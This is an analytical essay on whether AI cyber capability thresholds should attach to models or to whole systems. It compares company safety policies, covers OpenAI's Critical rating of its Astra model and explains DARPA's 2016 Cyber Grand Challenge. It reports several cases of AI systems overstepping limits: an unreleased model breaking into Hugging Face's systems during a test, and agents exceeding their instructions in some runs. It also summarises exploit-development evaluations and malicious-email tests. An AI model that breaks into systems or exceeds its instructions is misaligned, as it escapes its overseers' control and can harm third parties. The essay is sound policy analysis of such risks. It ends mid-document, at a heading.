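# Should cyber capability thresholds apply to AI models or to whole systems?

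## Capability thresholds, models and the systems built around them

A cyber capability threshold is a level of hacking ability that an AI developer defines in advance, promising stronger safeguards once one of its models reaches it. Developers usually make this promise in a frontier safety policy, a document that commits them to testing their models for dangerous abilities and adding safeguards when those abilities appear. The first such policy dates from September 2023. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one, and nine of the policies contained capability thresholds, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, the research organisation that first proposed such policies. A model by itself only turns text into more text. It needs other software to search a program for flaws or break into anything, and that software can greatly change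 the result of a test.

*SWE-Test* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) set 60 tasks on real programs such as PHP and OpenSSL. The AI got a program's source code and had to write an input that would make the program run one particular branch, meaning code that runs only if some condition holds. It could send its attempts to a checker, which reported roughly how close each had come. Qwen3.7-Max, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, solved 18 of the 60 tasks inside Claude Code, Anthropic's software for turning a model into a coding assistant. It solved 8 inside Qwen Coder, which Alibaba built for its own models, 1 inside OpenAI's Codex, and none inside Terminus 2, a generic program of the same kind.

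Qwen3.7-Max had only one try at each task in each setting, so some of the difference between settings is luck. In Codex and Terminus 2, for example, it did slightly better with no checker to consult, which is hard to explain except as noise. But noise of that size doesn't explain the difference between 18 passes and 0. Shi and colleagues base their conclusion about the surrounding software on two models and decline to generalise further. Still, Qwen3.7-Max passed 30% of tasks in one setting and 0% in another, and it isn't obvious which figure describes the model's ability to do this sort of work.

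### What a threshold is for

*Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, argues for setting thresholds in advance rather than deciding how to respond to each new model as it appears. The Forum is an industry body to which most of the large American developers belong. Some safeguards take a long time to prepare, and decisions about them tend to become ad hoc without a threshold set beforehand. A published threshold also gives outsiders a standard to hold the company to.

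Regulators and developers could also set thresholds based on training compute or risk. The amount of computing used to train a model is easier to measure than its capability, but a small model can be dangerous and a very large one harmless. Risk would be the most direct choice, and aviation regulators already limit the probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour, but they have accident records to work from, which AI developers lack. Capability thresholds are a compromise, and the Frontier Model Forum concedes that on their own they can fail to account for how people use a system after its release.

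Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes two cyber risks that most developers worry about. The first is uplift, which is how much more a person can do with an AI tool than with other available resources. Developers fear that it could let a novice carry out a sophisticated attack. The second is an AI that carries out a whole attack without human guidance. Nearly every company also treats the discovery of zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's maintainers, as a sign of a serious jump in capability.

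Company policies differ in what they require once a model crosses a capability threshold. Eleven of the twelve policies in METR's comparison cover protection of the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because a thief with the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. All twelve cover measures for how the company makes the model available to users. Nine set conditions for calling off a release, and eight set conditions for halting development.

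On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached "Critical", the higher of its two cyber thresholds. It brought in isolated testing environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and paused internal work that did not yet meet the new rules. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI also began to monitor everything Astra did as an agent, which required roughly 20% extra computing. For reasons unrelated to the threshold, OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks that summer, after a different unreleased model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test.

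On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical designation, the company's first. Crossing the threshold did not prevent release, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced two days later. A small group of testers got the advanced cyber functions first, while the general public got a more restricted version. OpenAI acknowledged that the restrictions would also block some legitimate defensive work, according to Fried (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*. It therefore matters where the threshold is set and what is judged to have crossed it. OpenAI gave the designation to the model, but the ability it described was one that Astra has "with the right tools and access", and those tools are not part of the model.

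### Model, scaffold and whole system

A model is a trained neural network, defined by its weights. Nearly all the models relevant here are large language models. A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and a control loop, so that the model's output can trigger actions and the results can return as new input. Claude Code, Codex, Qwen Coder and Terminus 2 are scaffolds. A whole system is one or more models together with the scaffold, conventional tools, a computing budget and any human operators.

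The distinction between a model, its scaffold and the whole system also applies outside hacking. In the CORE-Bench test, an AI reruns the code behind published scientific papers and answers questions about the results. The model might be Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and the scaffold might be Claude Code or CORE-Agent. The whole system also includes the programming language that runs the paper's code, the computing time the testers allow, and anyone who steps in when an installation fails.

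*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), a study of this test, held the model fixed and changed the scaffold. Inside Claude Code, Opus 4.6 took 41% of its answers from text that the unmodified code printed and 3% from looking at a chart. Inside CORE-Agent, it took 21% from printed text and 31% from charts. The scaffold changed how the model did the work, and the paper concludes that the effects of model and scaffold are "not cleanly separable". This makes it hard to assign, say, two thirds of an ability to the model and the rest to its surroundings.

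The definition should include the computing budget because the budget can affect which tasks an agent solves. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that agents solved about 8% of its cyber tasks only after it raised their allowance from 10 million to 50 million tokens (fragments of text, often words or parts of words). How well an agent used the larger allowance seemed to depend on the model, though AISI could not determine precisely how much the scaffold contributed. AISI has also pointed out that a single benchmark score does not show how much computing the testers let the agent use.

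A cyber reasoning system is a whole system that finds, proves or repairs software flaws without human help. DARPA, the US military's research agency, has run two large contests between such systems. The first was in 2016, before large language models existed.

### How machines find flaws

Many of the parts inside a cyber reasoning system are older than language models. A toy program is enough to show what they do and why engineers want more than one of them:

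```
n = int(input())    # a whole number from 0 to 4,294,967,295
if 7 * n + 12 == 86419765:
    crash()
print("fine")
```

The toy program prints "fine" for every number except one. Fuzzing means running a program on very many generated inputs to find those that make it fail. A fuzzer that picks numbers at random has about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of finding the right one on each try, so at 10,000 tries a second it would need five days on average. Real fuzzers track which parts of the program each input reaches, keep the inputs that reach new parts, and make small changes to those. This doesn't help with the toy program, because every wrong number takes the same path through it. On real software it works very well at first, but the gains shrink. Shi and colleagues, who used a fuzzer to find the branches for their tasks, describe coverage that rises steeply and then flattens, with the easy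 branches reached well within 72 hours. A fuzzer also needs a fuzzing harness, a small program that feeds its inputs to the code under test, which is unrelated to a scaffold.

Symbolic execution treats the input as an unknown and solves for values that drive the program down a chosen path. The tool follows the code with the input as a variable, n, and finds that the crash requires 7n + 12 = 86,419,765. A solver then returns 12,345,679 at once. This is harder in real programs, which contain thousands of conditions. Thirty independent yes-or-no conditions in a row already make more than a billion possible paths, and some conditions, such as a check on a cryptographic hash, are equations that no solver can solve in practice.

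A language model can read function names and comments, work out what the programmer seems to have intended, and guess where the code does something else. Shi and colleagues mention a sixteen-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used media library, that an AI agent found on a line fuzzers had run more than five million times. A fuzzer can run a faulty line many times without creating the conditions that trigger the flaw, while a model can sometimes identify those conditions by reading the code.

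Reading code has its own weakness, as Shi and colleagues found when they analyzed the failures of seven models, all run in Claude Code. The models reached the right function in 75.2% of attempts, but satisfied the condition guarding the target in fewer than half of those. Satisfying it requires working out the exact input, which a solver does instantly in the toy program, though real conditions are far more complicated than one line of arithmetic. Removing the checker, with the same models and scaffold, lowered the average pass rate from 36.4% to 19.3%.

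The number 12,345,679 is a proof of vulnerability, an input that demonstrates a flaw by triggering it, usually causing a crash. Someone who produces it has done vulnerability discovery, which is finding a security flaw in software. Exploit development is turning a known flaw into a means of unauthorised control or access, and it can be much harder. The toy program offers nothing to control, so a crash is the most anyone could achieve. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) also stresses the difference between the two abilities, but it counts a deliberate crash as an exploit.

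The distinction between discovering flaws and developing exploits matters because evidence about one ability can be much clearer than evidence about the other. Claude Mythos Preview is a model that Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026 so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI estimated that it was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploit development. The evidence on discovery is less clear. Serious flaws recorded by 21 large organisations were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May, but Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits to the search, so the rise may reflect spending as much as the model. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited library that other AI tools had already examined, got one minor flaw and four false alarms from Mythos Preview. Discovery may well depend more on budget and surrounding software than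 exploit development does, so a result about one shouldn't count as a result about the other.

### The argument under test

The case for moving the thresholds goes like this:

1. Frontier safety policies attach their cyber thresholds to models.
2. Much cyber capability lies in the system around the model.
3. Testing a model before release does not capture that part.
4. So thresholds should attach to whole systems.

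The first three are premises, and each is tested separately below, before the conclusion. Premise 1 has to be checked against documents whose wording is ambiguous. The Frontier Model Forum refers to "models or systems" when it explains what thresholds apply to, and OpenAI's remark about tools and access has already shown that a sentence about a model can cover more than the model itself.

The Qwen result supports premise 2, but the evidence from *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) is more mixed. The researchers ran an authorised security test on a university network of about 8,000 machines and scored ten professionals and several AI agents on the difficulty and severity of the flaws they found. OpenAI's model GPT-5 scored 53.2 in ARTEMIS, the researchers' own scaffold, 38.6 in Codex and 19.4 in a scaffold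 called CyAgent. On Cybench, a set of self-contained hacking exercises, GPT-5 solved 48.6% in ARTEMIS and 45.9% in CyAgent, a difference they attribute to chance. They think ARTEMIS adds no security knowledge, only better planning and persistence on long, untidy jobs. In the network test, Codex stopped after less than 20 minutes, while ARTEMIS kept going for the full ten hours that counted. These are single runs, but if the pattern is real, how much premise 2 matters depends on the kind of work.

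Premise 3 depends on elicitation, the effort evaluators make to bring out a model's full ability through prompting, tools, scaffolding or further training. Developers give models hacking tools and scaffolds during testing for this purpose, although the Frontier Model Forum admits that the methods are so unstandardised that results from different developers are hard to compare. The question is how large an elicitation gap remains between what a test measured and what a better system could get from the same model. This question is most pressing for open-weight models, because anyone can download and run the weights, and someone unknown to the developer may build that better system a year after the test.

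That same stranger is a problem for the conclusion. Even if all three premises hold, step 4 follows only if someone can test whole systems and act on the results, and a developer cannot test a system that nobody has built yet.

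## What company safety policies set their cyber thresholds on

Premise 1, that frontier safety policies attach their cyber thresholds to models, depends partly on how the thresholds are worded. A threshold that begins "the model can" is about a model, at least on its face, but a description of a break-in that doesn't specify who or what carries it out could be about almost anything. In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum listed the cyber thresholds of six members as of that January. Two months earlier, METR had quoted the same companies' general explanations of what their thresholds are. The cyber thresholds and the general explanations often have different grammatical subjects.

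| Company | What the cyber threshold describes | Its subject | Subject of the general definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Helping a moderately skilled person find valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation | "AI at this level" | "model capabilities" |
| Anthropic | Significantly enhancing or automating sophisticated, destructive attacks | None ("the ability to") | "a model" |
| Google DeepMind | Enough uplift in high-impact attacks to add severe harm | None ("provides") | "models or systems", then "a model" |
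| Meta | Automated break-in to a well-protected company network; automated discovery and exploitation of critical zero-days; mass fraud | None (an outcome) | "frontier AI", then "a model" |
| Microsoft | Four levels of help to attackers, from finding public information to exploiting major flaws | "the model" | "a model" |
| OpenAI | High: automated attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or automated discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. Critical: the same kind of work against many well-protected critical systems, with no human involved | "the model"; once, "a tool-augmented model" | "an AI system" |

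Of the six companies, only Microsoft refers solely to a model in both its general definition of a threshold and its cyber threshold. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta don't specify in their cyber thresholds whether they mean a model or a system, so readers have to infer it from the general definition. Google DeepMind's general definition says thresholds mark the point where "frontier AI models or systems" may pose a heightened risk of severe harm, but the company sets each one at the minimal set of capabilities "a model must possess" to cause that harm. It therefore rates the model even where a system may cause the harm.

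Meta's thresholds come closest to describing whole systems. The first is the automated, end-to-end compromise of a fully patched corporate network that uses multi-factor authentication. Read literally, that description could cover a machine built entirely from fuzzers and solvers. Meta rules this out by also considering how far frontier AI would "uniquely enable" the attack, and it grades its lower risk levels by the uplift a model provides. That's sensible, but Meta must then separate the model's contribution from that of everything around it, and the researchers who studied CORE-Bench found no clean way to do that.

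OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the opposite pattern. Its general definition covers what "an AI system" might do alone or help someone do, but its cyber thresholds refer to the model. The exception is one half of the Critical level, where "a tool-augmented model" finds zero-days and builds working exploits for them. In the other half, a "model", with no mention of tools, plans and carries out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target. It is unclear why only the first half specifies tools, since carrying out an attack needs them at least as much.

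When OpenAI restated the Critical level in August and September 2026, it dropped "tool-augmented" and wrote "the model" throughout. The longer phrase still appears in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second policy for complying with new AI laws. The new wording probably didn't change the threshold's substance, because OpenAI still gave its model access to tools when testing against it. But if OpenAI can drop the qualifier without changing the test, the noun a policy uses is weak evidence of what its threshold covers.

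The law may encourage companies to set thresholds on models. METR quotes the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and California's Senate Bill 53, which both define thresholds by what a model can do. METR's comparison also includes NVIDIA, which sorts risk by a model's capabilities, intended use and level of autonomy. Intended use and autonomy are properties of the system at least as much as of the model. But METR does not list NVIDIA among the nine companies with capability thresholds, so NVIDIA's approach shows only that a company can include system properties in its policy.

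### Uplift to non-experts and autonomous attack

Most of these thresholds are based on how much the AI helps non-experts carry out attacks (uplift) or whether it can carry out attacks on its own. Uplift thresholds naturally apply to the model, because a chatbot can give a novice useful advice with very little software around it. Testers can measure uplift in a controlled trial that gives some people the AI and others a search engine.

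A model's measured uplift depends on what it is compared with. Amazon compares it with other publicly available research and tools, so its threshold can move even if the model doesn't change. For example, if someone releases a much better free fuzzer, the model adds less. When OpenAI decides which risks to track, it asks whether people could already cause the harm with the tools of, for example, 2021. Because that baseline is fixed, it becomes less realistic every year.

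The Frontier Model Forum admits that nobody has settled how much uplift counts as "significant", and that developers have to use their judgement. It also points out that most policies concentrate on low-skilled attackers and generally leave out the highly skilled, well-funded groups that could do the most harm. Microsoft's highest level is an exception, since it includes help to a "well-resourced and expert actor". The omission matters more if premise 2 is right, because expert groups are also the most able to build a better system around a model than the one its developer tested.

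A threshold for autonomous attack, by contrast, already describes the behaviour of a system, because a model cannot carry out an attack without a scaffold and tools. The Forum switches terms here, from "AI models" that help non-experts to "AI systems" that automate attacks.

It divides tests in a similar way. Quizzes on security knowledge and checks on whether a model refuses harmful requests need only the model, while hacking exercises and simulated networks require an agent with tools. When a company says that a model has crossed a threshold for autonomous attack, it is therefore attributing to the model a result it observed in a whole system.

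*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 policy, objects that OpenAI's High level depends on "automating" attacks or the discovery of flaws, while AI might make human hackers far more productive well before it automates their work. A skilled person working with a model is a whole system too, and possibly a more dangerous one than the model working alone. The High level does apply to a model that removes bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, "including by" automating them, so automation need not be the only way to qualify. However, the two examples that follow are both about automation, so a company looking for a reason not to apply the threshold would have one.

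### What OpenAI means by a covered system

OpenAI's thresholds appear to apply to whole systems, because its policy attaches duties to "covered systems". A system that reaches High must have adequate safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches Critical must also have them during development. Under the 2025 text, OpenAI halts further development at Critical until it has worked out what safeguards would be adequate.

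OpenAI's examples of "covered deployments" include every frontier model it plans to release and any agentic system that substantially advances the frontier of capability, even one that only its own staff use. They also include major changes to how people can use an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it, publishing its weights or adding significant new features. Distilled models (smaller models trained to imitate larger ones) and updated models are covered if they turn out unexpectedly capable. OpenAI could therefore reassess a model because of what the company has built around it.

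There is some precedent for rating a product, though not in cybersecurity. OpenAI's agent product ChatGPT Agent, released in July 2025, received its own rating of High for biological risk, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025).

However, the same policy often reverts to treating the model as the unit it covers. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, decides unclear cases about "whether a model is covered", and "every covered model" then goes through the standard tests. The rule on agentic systems is also somewhat circular, because an agent needs testing if it substantially advances the frontier, and the most reliable way to find out whether it does is to test it. OpenAI therefore has to make a judgement before testing, and a scaffold that looks like a modest improvement might never reach the committee. For models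 that it fine-tunes or distils from one below High, OpenAI by default requires no further safety measures unless it has reason to suspect a significant jump in capability.

### What leads to a new test

By METR's count, all six companies in the table state when or how often they evaluate their models, and intend to bring out a model's full ability when they do. METR lists the usual times as during training, before deployment and after it. The Frontier Model Forum lists three common points for cyber tests as before the developer adds safeguards, after it adds them, and as close to release as possible, so that the test includes late gains from training. All three are timed to the model's development. Testers can measure what a model can do with a scaffold written after release only if they test after release, using that scaffold or one as good.

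Under its rules, OpenAI tests every new frontier model before release. It tests a model again after further training if the model may have gained enough capability to cross a threshold that its existing safeguards don't address. It also tests a new agent product if the product substantially advances the frontier, and a new feature if the feature makes the last assessment out of date. OpenAI's examples of what prompts a test don't include the passage of time, or a better scaffold unless OpenAI itself deploys it.

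OpenAI's testing instructions do cover scaffolds. It aims to measure what an attacker could get from the model by testing with the "best presently-available scaffolds", the strongest settings and a version of the model that almost never refuses. If OpenAI plans to publish the weights, testers should also try fine-tuning. Because scaffolds keep improving, OpenAI treats any single test result as a lower bound on what people may later get from the model.

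OpenAI also promises to watch for better techniques and to "reassess our evaluations as needed". That commits it to improving its tests, but not necessarily to rerunning them on older models. If an outsider published a scaffold that doubled the number of flaws an older OpenAI model could find, OpenAI could reasonably decide to test the model again, but the policy doesn't clearly require it to, because OpenAI hasn't deployed anything new. Even a firm promise to retest might not keep up with outside work.

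OpenAI has dealt with some of the uncertainty by treating models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out. Its governance framework notes this practice and provides for safety margins (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI published the framework in May, and kept the older *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation of its approach. It applied the same reasoning in August, when it announced that Astra might be Critical, and the previous December, when it decided to plan as though each new model could reach High in cybersecurity. The December decision came after scores on a set of hacking exercises rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November, according to Axios. This approach can substitute for re-testing as long as the safety margin is larger than the gap between the capability measured in the test and that of the best system later built on the model, but OpenAI has not put a number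 on either.

### How OpenAI classified its 2026 models

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, and by September it had rated one Critical. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, gives the evidence for the Critical rating.

On ExploitBench, an automated benchmark that tests whether a model can turn known flaws in the JavaScript engine V8 into working exploits, Astra scored 100% even at its lowest reasoning effort. OpenAI suspects that memory inflated this score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that one. OpenAI therefore built a second version from flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended, and Astra scored 31.5% on it. Two other models in the same family scored lower: GPT-6 Sol reached at most 5.5%, and GPT-6 Luna scored zero.

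The more important evidence came from long laboratory attempts to attack real, widely used software. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the target's source code and common research tools, then supervised without offering ideas. They ran it in the standard Codex scaffold, with web access and up to 64 subagents, helpers that an agent can assign parts of a job. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a browser. The experts then found that this build lacked some of the public version's protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the public version. In a separate test, it took full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user account within 12 hours.

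This is strong evidence that the system in the laboratory could do these things. But OpenAI reports the result for only one setup, so we can't tell how much the 64 subagents or the web access contributed. The system also worked without human ideas. OpenAI notes that most research of this kind pairs an agent with a human expert who steers it away from dead ends, and such a team might well have been faster.

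Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, also found a large improvement, but Astra was less successful against the best-protected targets. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. Its successes included zero-days in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Irregular ran its tests without public internet access, which might explain part of the difference, but the targets also differed, so there is no way to tell.

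The Critical level requires working exploits in "many" hardened critical systems. OpenAI's experts described success against one browser and one operating system, and the outside testers had no success against any fully hardened target. Calling that "many" takes some judgement, which the policy allows because the final decision is based on all the evidence together. The decision seems right given what Astra did in a few days without help, but it relied heavily on what one particular system had done, even though it was a decision about a model.

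OpenAI rated GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna High based on automated tests, where GPT-6 Sol did about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already rated High. This is reasonable, and the gap between 5.5% and 31.5% on the newer flaws is wide. But the reported case for rating these two models below Critical did not include the long laboratory attempts that contributed most to Astra's rating. If much cyber capability does lie in the surrounding system, models just below the Critical threshold most need testing in an elaborate setup.

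Even the automated scores depend on more than the model. On SEC-bench Pro, a test of finding flaws in JavaScript engines, the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 79.1% and the newer GPT-6 Sol scored 66.3%. The older model scored higher because it used more tokens, and at similar token counts the two were roughly level. Both models are classified as High, so the difference did not affect their classification in this case.

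### An agent product with an inherited rating

On 29 September 2026 OpenAI added "dots" to the Astra system card. Dots are agents that run continuously on Astra, each with its own cloud computer and browser, and hand parts of their work to subagents. Their scaffold lets them work for much longer than an ordinary session. These features made dots a good candidate for a separate cyber assessment under the rule on agentic systems.

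OpenAI did test dots separately for some risks. It sent them 16,600 malicious emails, and none was scored as a success for the attacker. Its cyber safeguards blocked 87.5% of high-risk requests, compared with 85% in the baseline setup. Dots overstepped their instructions in 8.6% of runs with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% of runs with ten. For cyber capability, however, OpenAI only noted that Astra powers dots and that it treats Astra as Critical, and referred readers to Astra's results.

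Inheriting the model's rating did no harm here, because Critical is the highest level. It would be much riskier with a High model, because a scaffold might raise the model's performance to Critical and the copied rating would then be too low. OpenAI's policy doesn't require it to copy the rating in that case, and the rule on agentic systems suggests that it should run a new test. But dots are the clearest available example of how OpenAI rates a new agent built on an existing model, and OpenAI gave them the model's rating.

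### What the safeguards apply to

The safeguards depend much less on the model alone. Some protect the weights. For example, OpenAI encrypts Astra's checkpoints (saved copies of the model) and limits who can access them. Others depend on what the model is connected to. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company requires monitoring for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and for tests when either involves tools and a model at least as capable as Sol. For Astra, it requires monitoring for every use with tools. The strictest isolation applies to Astra and to all other cyber-related work, whichever model is used.

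These rules apply to combinations of a model, its tools and its task. OpenAI's policy also counts restrictions on the surrounding system as a safeguard, since a model with no access to the outside world has fewer ways to do harm. The rating is based on what someone could do with the model, so taking away its tools in a particular deployment doesn't lower the rating, but it can help to show that the deployment is safe.

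OpenAI may bring the two closer together. In the same August post, it promised to revise the *Preparedness Framework* to better reflect "the environments in which [future models] operate". Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was under way. In late September, OpenAI was still applying the old definition of High to GPT-6 Sol and Luna.

Premise 1 is mostly right, though the wording of the policies does little to show why. Three of the six cyber thresholds don't say what they apply to, and the threshold for autonomous attack makes sense only for a model with tools. But under their general definitions, the companies nearly always rate a model, and OpenAI applied its model's rating directly to a new agent product.

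A threshold on a model can still account for the system around it. OpenAI's rating is meant to reflect what Astra could do in the best system anyone can currently build, which the company estimates by testing a few such systems. If the estimate is good, the threshold already covers much of what supporters of whole-system thresholds want covered. A poor estimate would be a problem with the testing, which is the subject of premise 3. The approach works less well for a system that combines several models, perhaps from different companies, each below its developer's threshold. What such a system can do can't be attributed to any single model, so it isn't clear whose threshold it would cross.

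## Automated hacking without language models in 2016

Premise 2 is that much cyber capability lies in the system around the model. The extreme case would be a system that can hack without a language model. Seven such systems competed publicly in August 2016 in the Cyber Grand Challenge, which DARPA ran from 2014 to 2016. They found flaws in programs they had never analysed before, wrote working exploits for some and patched others, without human help.

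### The contest

More than 100 teams entered, and seven reached the final in Las Vegas. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, reported that they ranged in size from two people to more than 20 and that the contest's budget was $55 million. DARPA gave each finalist 64 servers. During the final, an air gap separated the machines from every outside network, and only a robot moving Blu-ray discs could carry data across it. The teams watched from near the stage and could not intervene.

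The official archive, Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, records 96 rounds over a little more than nine hours. In that time DARPA sent out 82 compiled programs without their source code. Each system defended its own copy of every program. It could submit patches for its copies and exploits for DARPA to run against the other six systems' copies.

The programs ran on DECREE, an operating system that DARPA wrote for the contest. Programs use system calls to request things like input or memory from the operating system. Linux has more than 300 of these calls and DECREE had seven, according to *Mechanical Phish* (Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues, 2018), an article about the system that came third. Having so few calls made symbolic execution easier, because this technique, which solves for the input that makes a program follow a chosen path, needs a hand-written description of what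 each call does. DECREE also had no files. *Cyber Grand Shellphish* (Team Shellphish, 2017), the same team's longer account, gives DECREE's simplicity as the main reason the contest was feasible at the time.

In each round, a system's score for each program was a product:

```
score = 100 × availability × security × evaluation
```

Availability ran from 0 to 1 and measured whether the system's copy still worked properly and at full speed. Security was 2 if no opponent had broken into that copy during the round, and 1 otherwise. Evaluation rose from 1 to 2 as the system's exploit worked against a larger share of opponents. A system could therefore score at most 400 points. Installing a patch took the program offline for a round, so the system scored zero on that program for that round.

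### How Mayhem divided the work

Mayhem, the winner, came from ForAllSecure, a Pittsburgh company that grew out of research at Carnegie Mellon University. *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* (2018), by Brumley, the company's chief executive, describes the design. The team had worked mainly on symbolic execution, but decided during the contest that looking for the best single technique was a mistake. They combined symbolic execution with fuzzing, which runs a program on many generated inputs, and fed each technique's results into the other.

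The toy program from earlier shows why this helps. Suppose that, instead of crashing when it received 12,345,679, it went on to read a long file, with thousands of branches for the different things the file might contain. A fuzzer would take days to find the number, while a symbolic executor could work it out but would then face more paths than it could follow. If the symbolic executor passes the number to the fuzzer, the fuzzer can keep that part of the input fixed and try thousands of variations of the file every second.

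In the contest, Mayhem's fuzzer found 67% of its flaws and its symbolic executor found 33%. Brumley warns that these figures count only the last step, because the symbolic executor often reached a promising part of a program first and the fuzzer found the flaw from there. The security company Trail of Bits saw a similar pattern in its own system during the qualifying round. Most of its crashes had started as recorded network traffic and then passed through the fuzzer, a symbolic executor and the fuzzer again, according to *How We Fared in the Cyber Grand Challenge* (2015).

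Mayhem also decided how to use its findings. It gave more computing time to programs in which it kept finding flaws. It tested its patches by replaying earlier inputs, and if a patch slowed a program by more than 5%, Mayhem might leave the flawed original in place.

The builders all agree that a fuzzer and a solver work better together than either does alone, but their agreement doesn't show how much better. In a mailing-list post, Aitel's *Re: DARPA CGC Recap* (2017), a sceptic asked whether adding a solver made a fuzzer 10% better or 1%. The size of the improvement can't be calculated from Mayhem's figures of 67% and 33%, because nobody knows what the fuzzer would have found by itself.

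ForAllSecure's *Applying Cyber Grand Challenge Technology To Real Software* provides some indirect evidence. An engineer at the company ran Mayhem on libbfd, a library for reading program files. Others had already fuzzed libbfd heavily, and reports of new flaws had tailed off, but Mayhem found more than 10 in about 60 hours on one workstation. This suggests that combining fuzzing with symbolic execution, as Mayhem does, finds flaws that fuzzing alone had missed. However, ForAllSecure sells Mayhem and did not report a fuzzer-only run for comparison.

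### The results

The final scores were close together. The table also includes Team Shellphish's estimate of the score a system would have earned by connecting and then doing nothing.

| System | Team | Score | Programs exploited, of 82 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayhem | ForAllSecure | 270,042 | 11 |
| Xandra | TECHx | 262,036 | 4 |
| *Idle system (estimate)* | | *255,678* | *0* |
| Mechanical Phish | Shellphish | 254,452 | 15 |
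| Rubeus | Deep Red | 251,759 | 6 |
| Galactica | CodeJitsu | 247,534 | 9 |
| Jima | CSDS | 246,437 | 2 |
| Crspy | disekt | 236,248 | 6 |

An idle system would have come third and won $750,000. In an independent analysis of the raw data, *the only winning move* (2016), fuzyll reached the same conclusion with a slightly higher estimate of 258,500 points. Both estimates may be somewhat too high, because some exploits that failed against patched programs might have worked on an idle system's unpatched ones. An idle system would have done well because few programs were ever exploited, so leaving them alone was usually safe, while systems lost a round of points for every patch.

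Mayhem broke down about halfway through the final and was nearly idle for much of it. It made its last successful attack in round 49. By then it had exploited 10 programs, and no other system had exploited more than 6. That count is better evidence of its skill than its final score, which it earned partly by being inactive.

Mechanical Phish had the opposite problem. It exploited the most programs but patched almost everything. Team Shellphish calculated that it would have won with 271,506 points if it had patched a program only after attacking it. It found exploitable crashes in more than 40 programs but produced exploits for only 15, partly because a stray line of code disabled one component and partly because of scheduling faults. Better scheduling and a different patching rule could have changed the result without improving its fuzzer or solver. This supports the broader idea behind premise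 2, that a system's ability depends on how its parts work together.

### Mayhem against human teams

The next day, Mayhem entered the Capture the Flag tournament at DEF CON, a hacking conference, where human teams attack each other's programs and defend their own. DARPA (2016) quoted its programme manager, Mike Walker, as saying that any finish other than last "would be shocking". Mayhem came last of 15 teams, with 72,047 points. The team above it scored 73,368, and the winner, a Carnegie Mellon team that Brumley also mentored, scored 113,555.

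Brumley calls Mayhem competitive because it was ahead of some human teams on two of the three days. The small gap in points may overstate its skill, though. The organisers had copied the Cyber Grand Challenge format so that a machine could take part, and in that format a system could score well while doing very little. Mayhem showed its skill more clearly when it exploited a line of code that the Carnegie Mellon team suspected was flawed but could not exploit. It did this by tracking a program state too complicated for a person to follow. But it looked only for the types of flaw its builders had programmed into it, whereas people can invent new kinds of attack.

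Shellphish had qualified for both contests, so it could run Mechanical Phish alongside its human players. Mechanical Phish used the inputs people typed while exploring a program as starting points for its own search, which took it deeper into programs than it would have got alone. The combined team came tenth. According to Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, Mechanical Phish produced more than half of the vulnerabilities the team found. A test of the machine alone would have missed those flaws, which is a reason to count human operators as part of the whole system.

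### What a threshold on weights would miss

A threshold defined on model weights could not have covered any of these systems, because developers apply such a threshold by testing a model. Mayhem had no model to test, so the threshold would not have applied even if Mayhem had beaten all 14 human teams.

Uplift thresholds count tools like Mayhem only as part of the baseline that a model is compared with. Shellphish published the code of Mechanical Phish after the contest. This let anyone with enough servers do more, but it slightly reduced the uplift that later models could provide.

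In their current policies, AI companies promise to control the danger that their own models add. A fuzzer written by somebody else is arguably not their responsibility, so the 2016 systems are no evidence that any company broke a promise. But those systems do show that a low rating for a model doesn't limit what a system containing it can do, since the rest of the system may be able to hack by itself.

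This is still weaker than premise 2, which says that *much* of the capability lies outside the model. The 2016 systems would support that premise only if they had been good at attacking the software people actually use.

### How far the ability carried over

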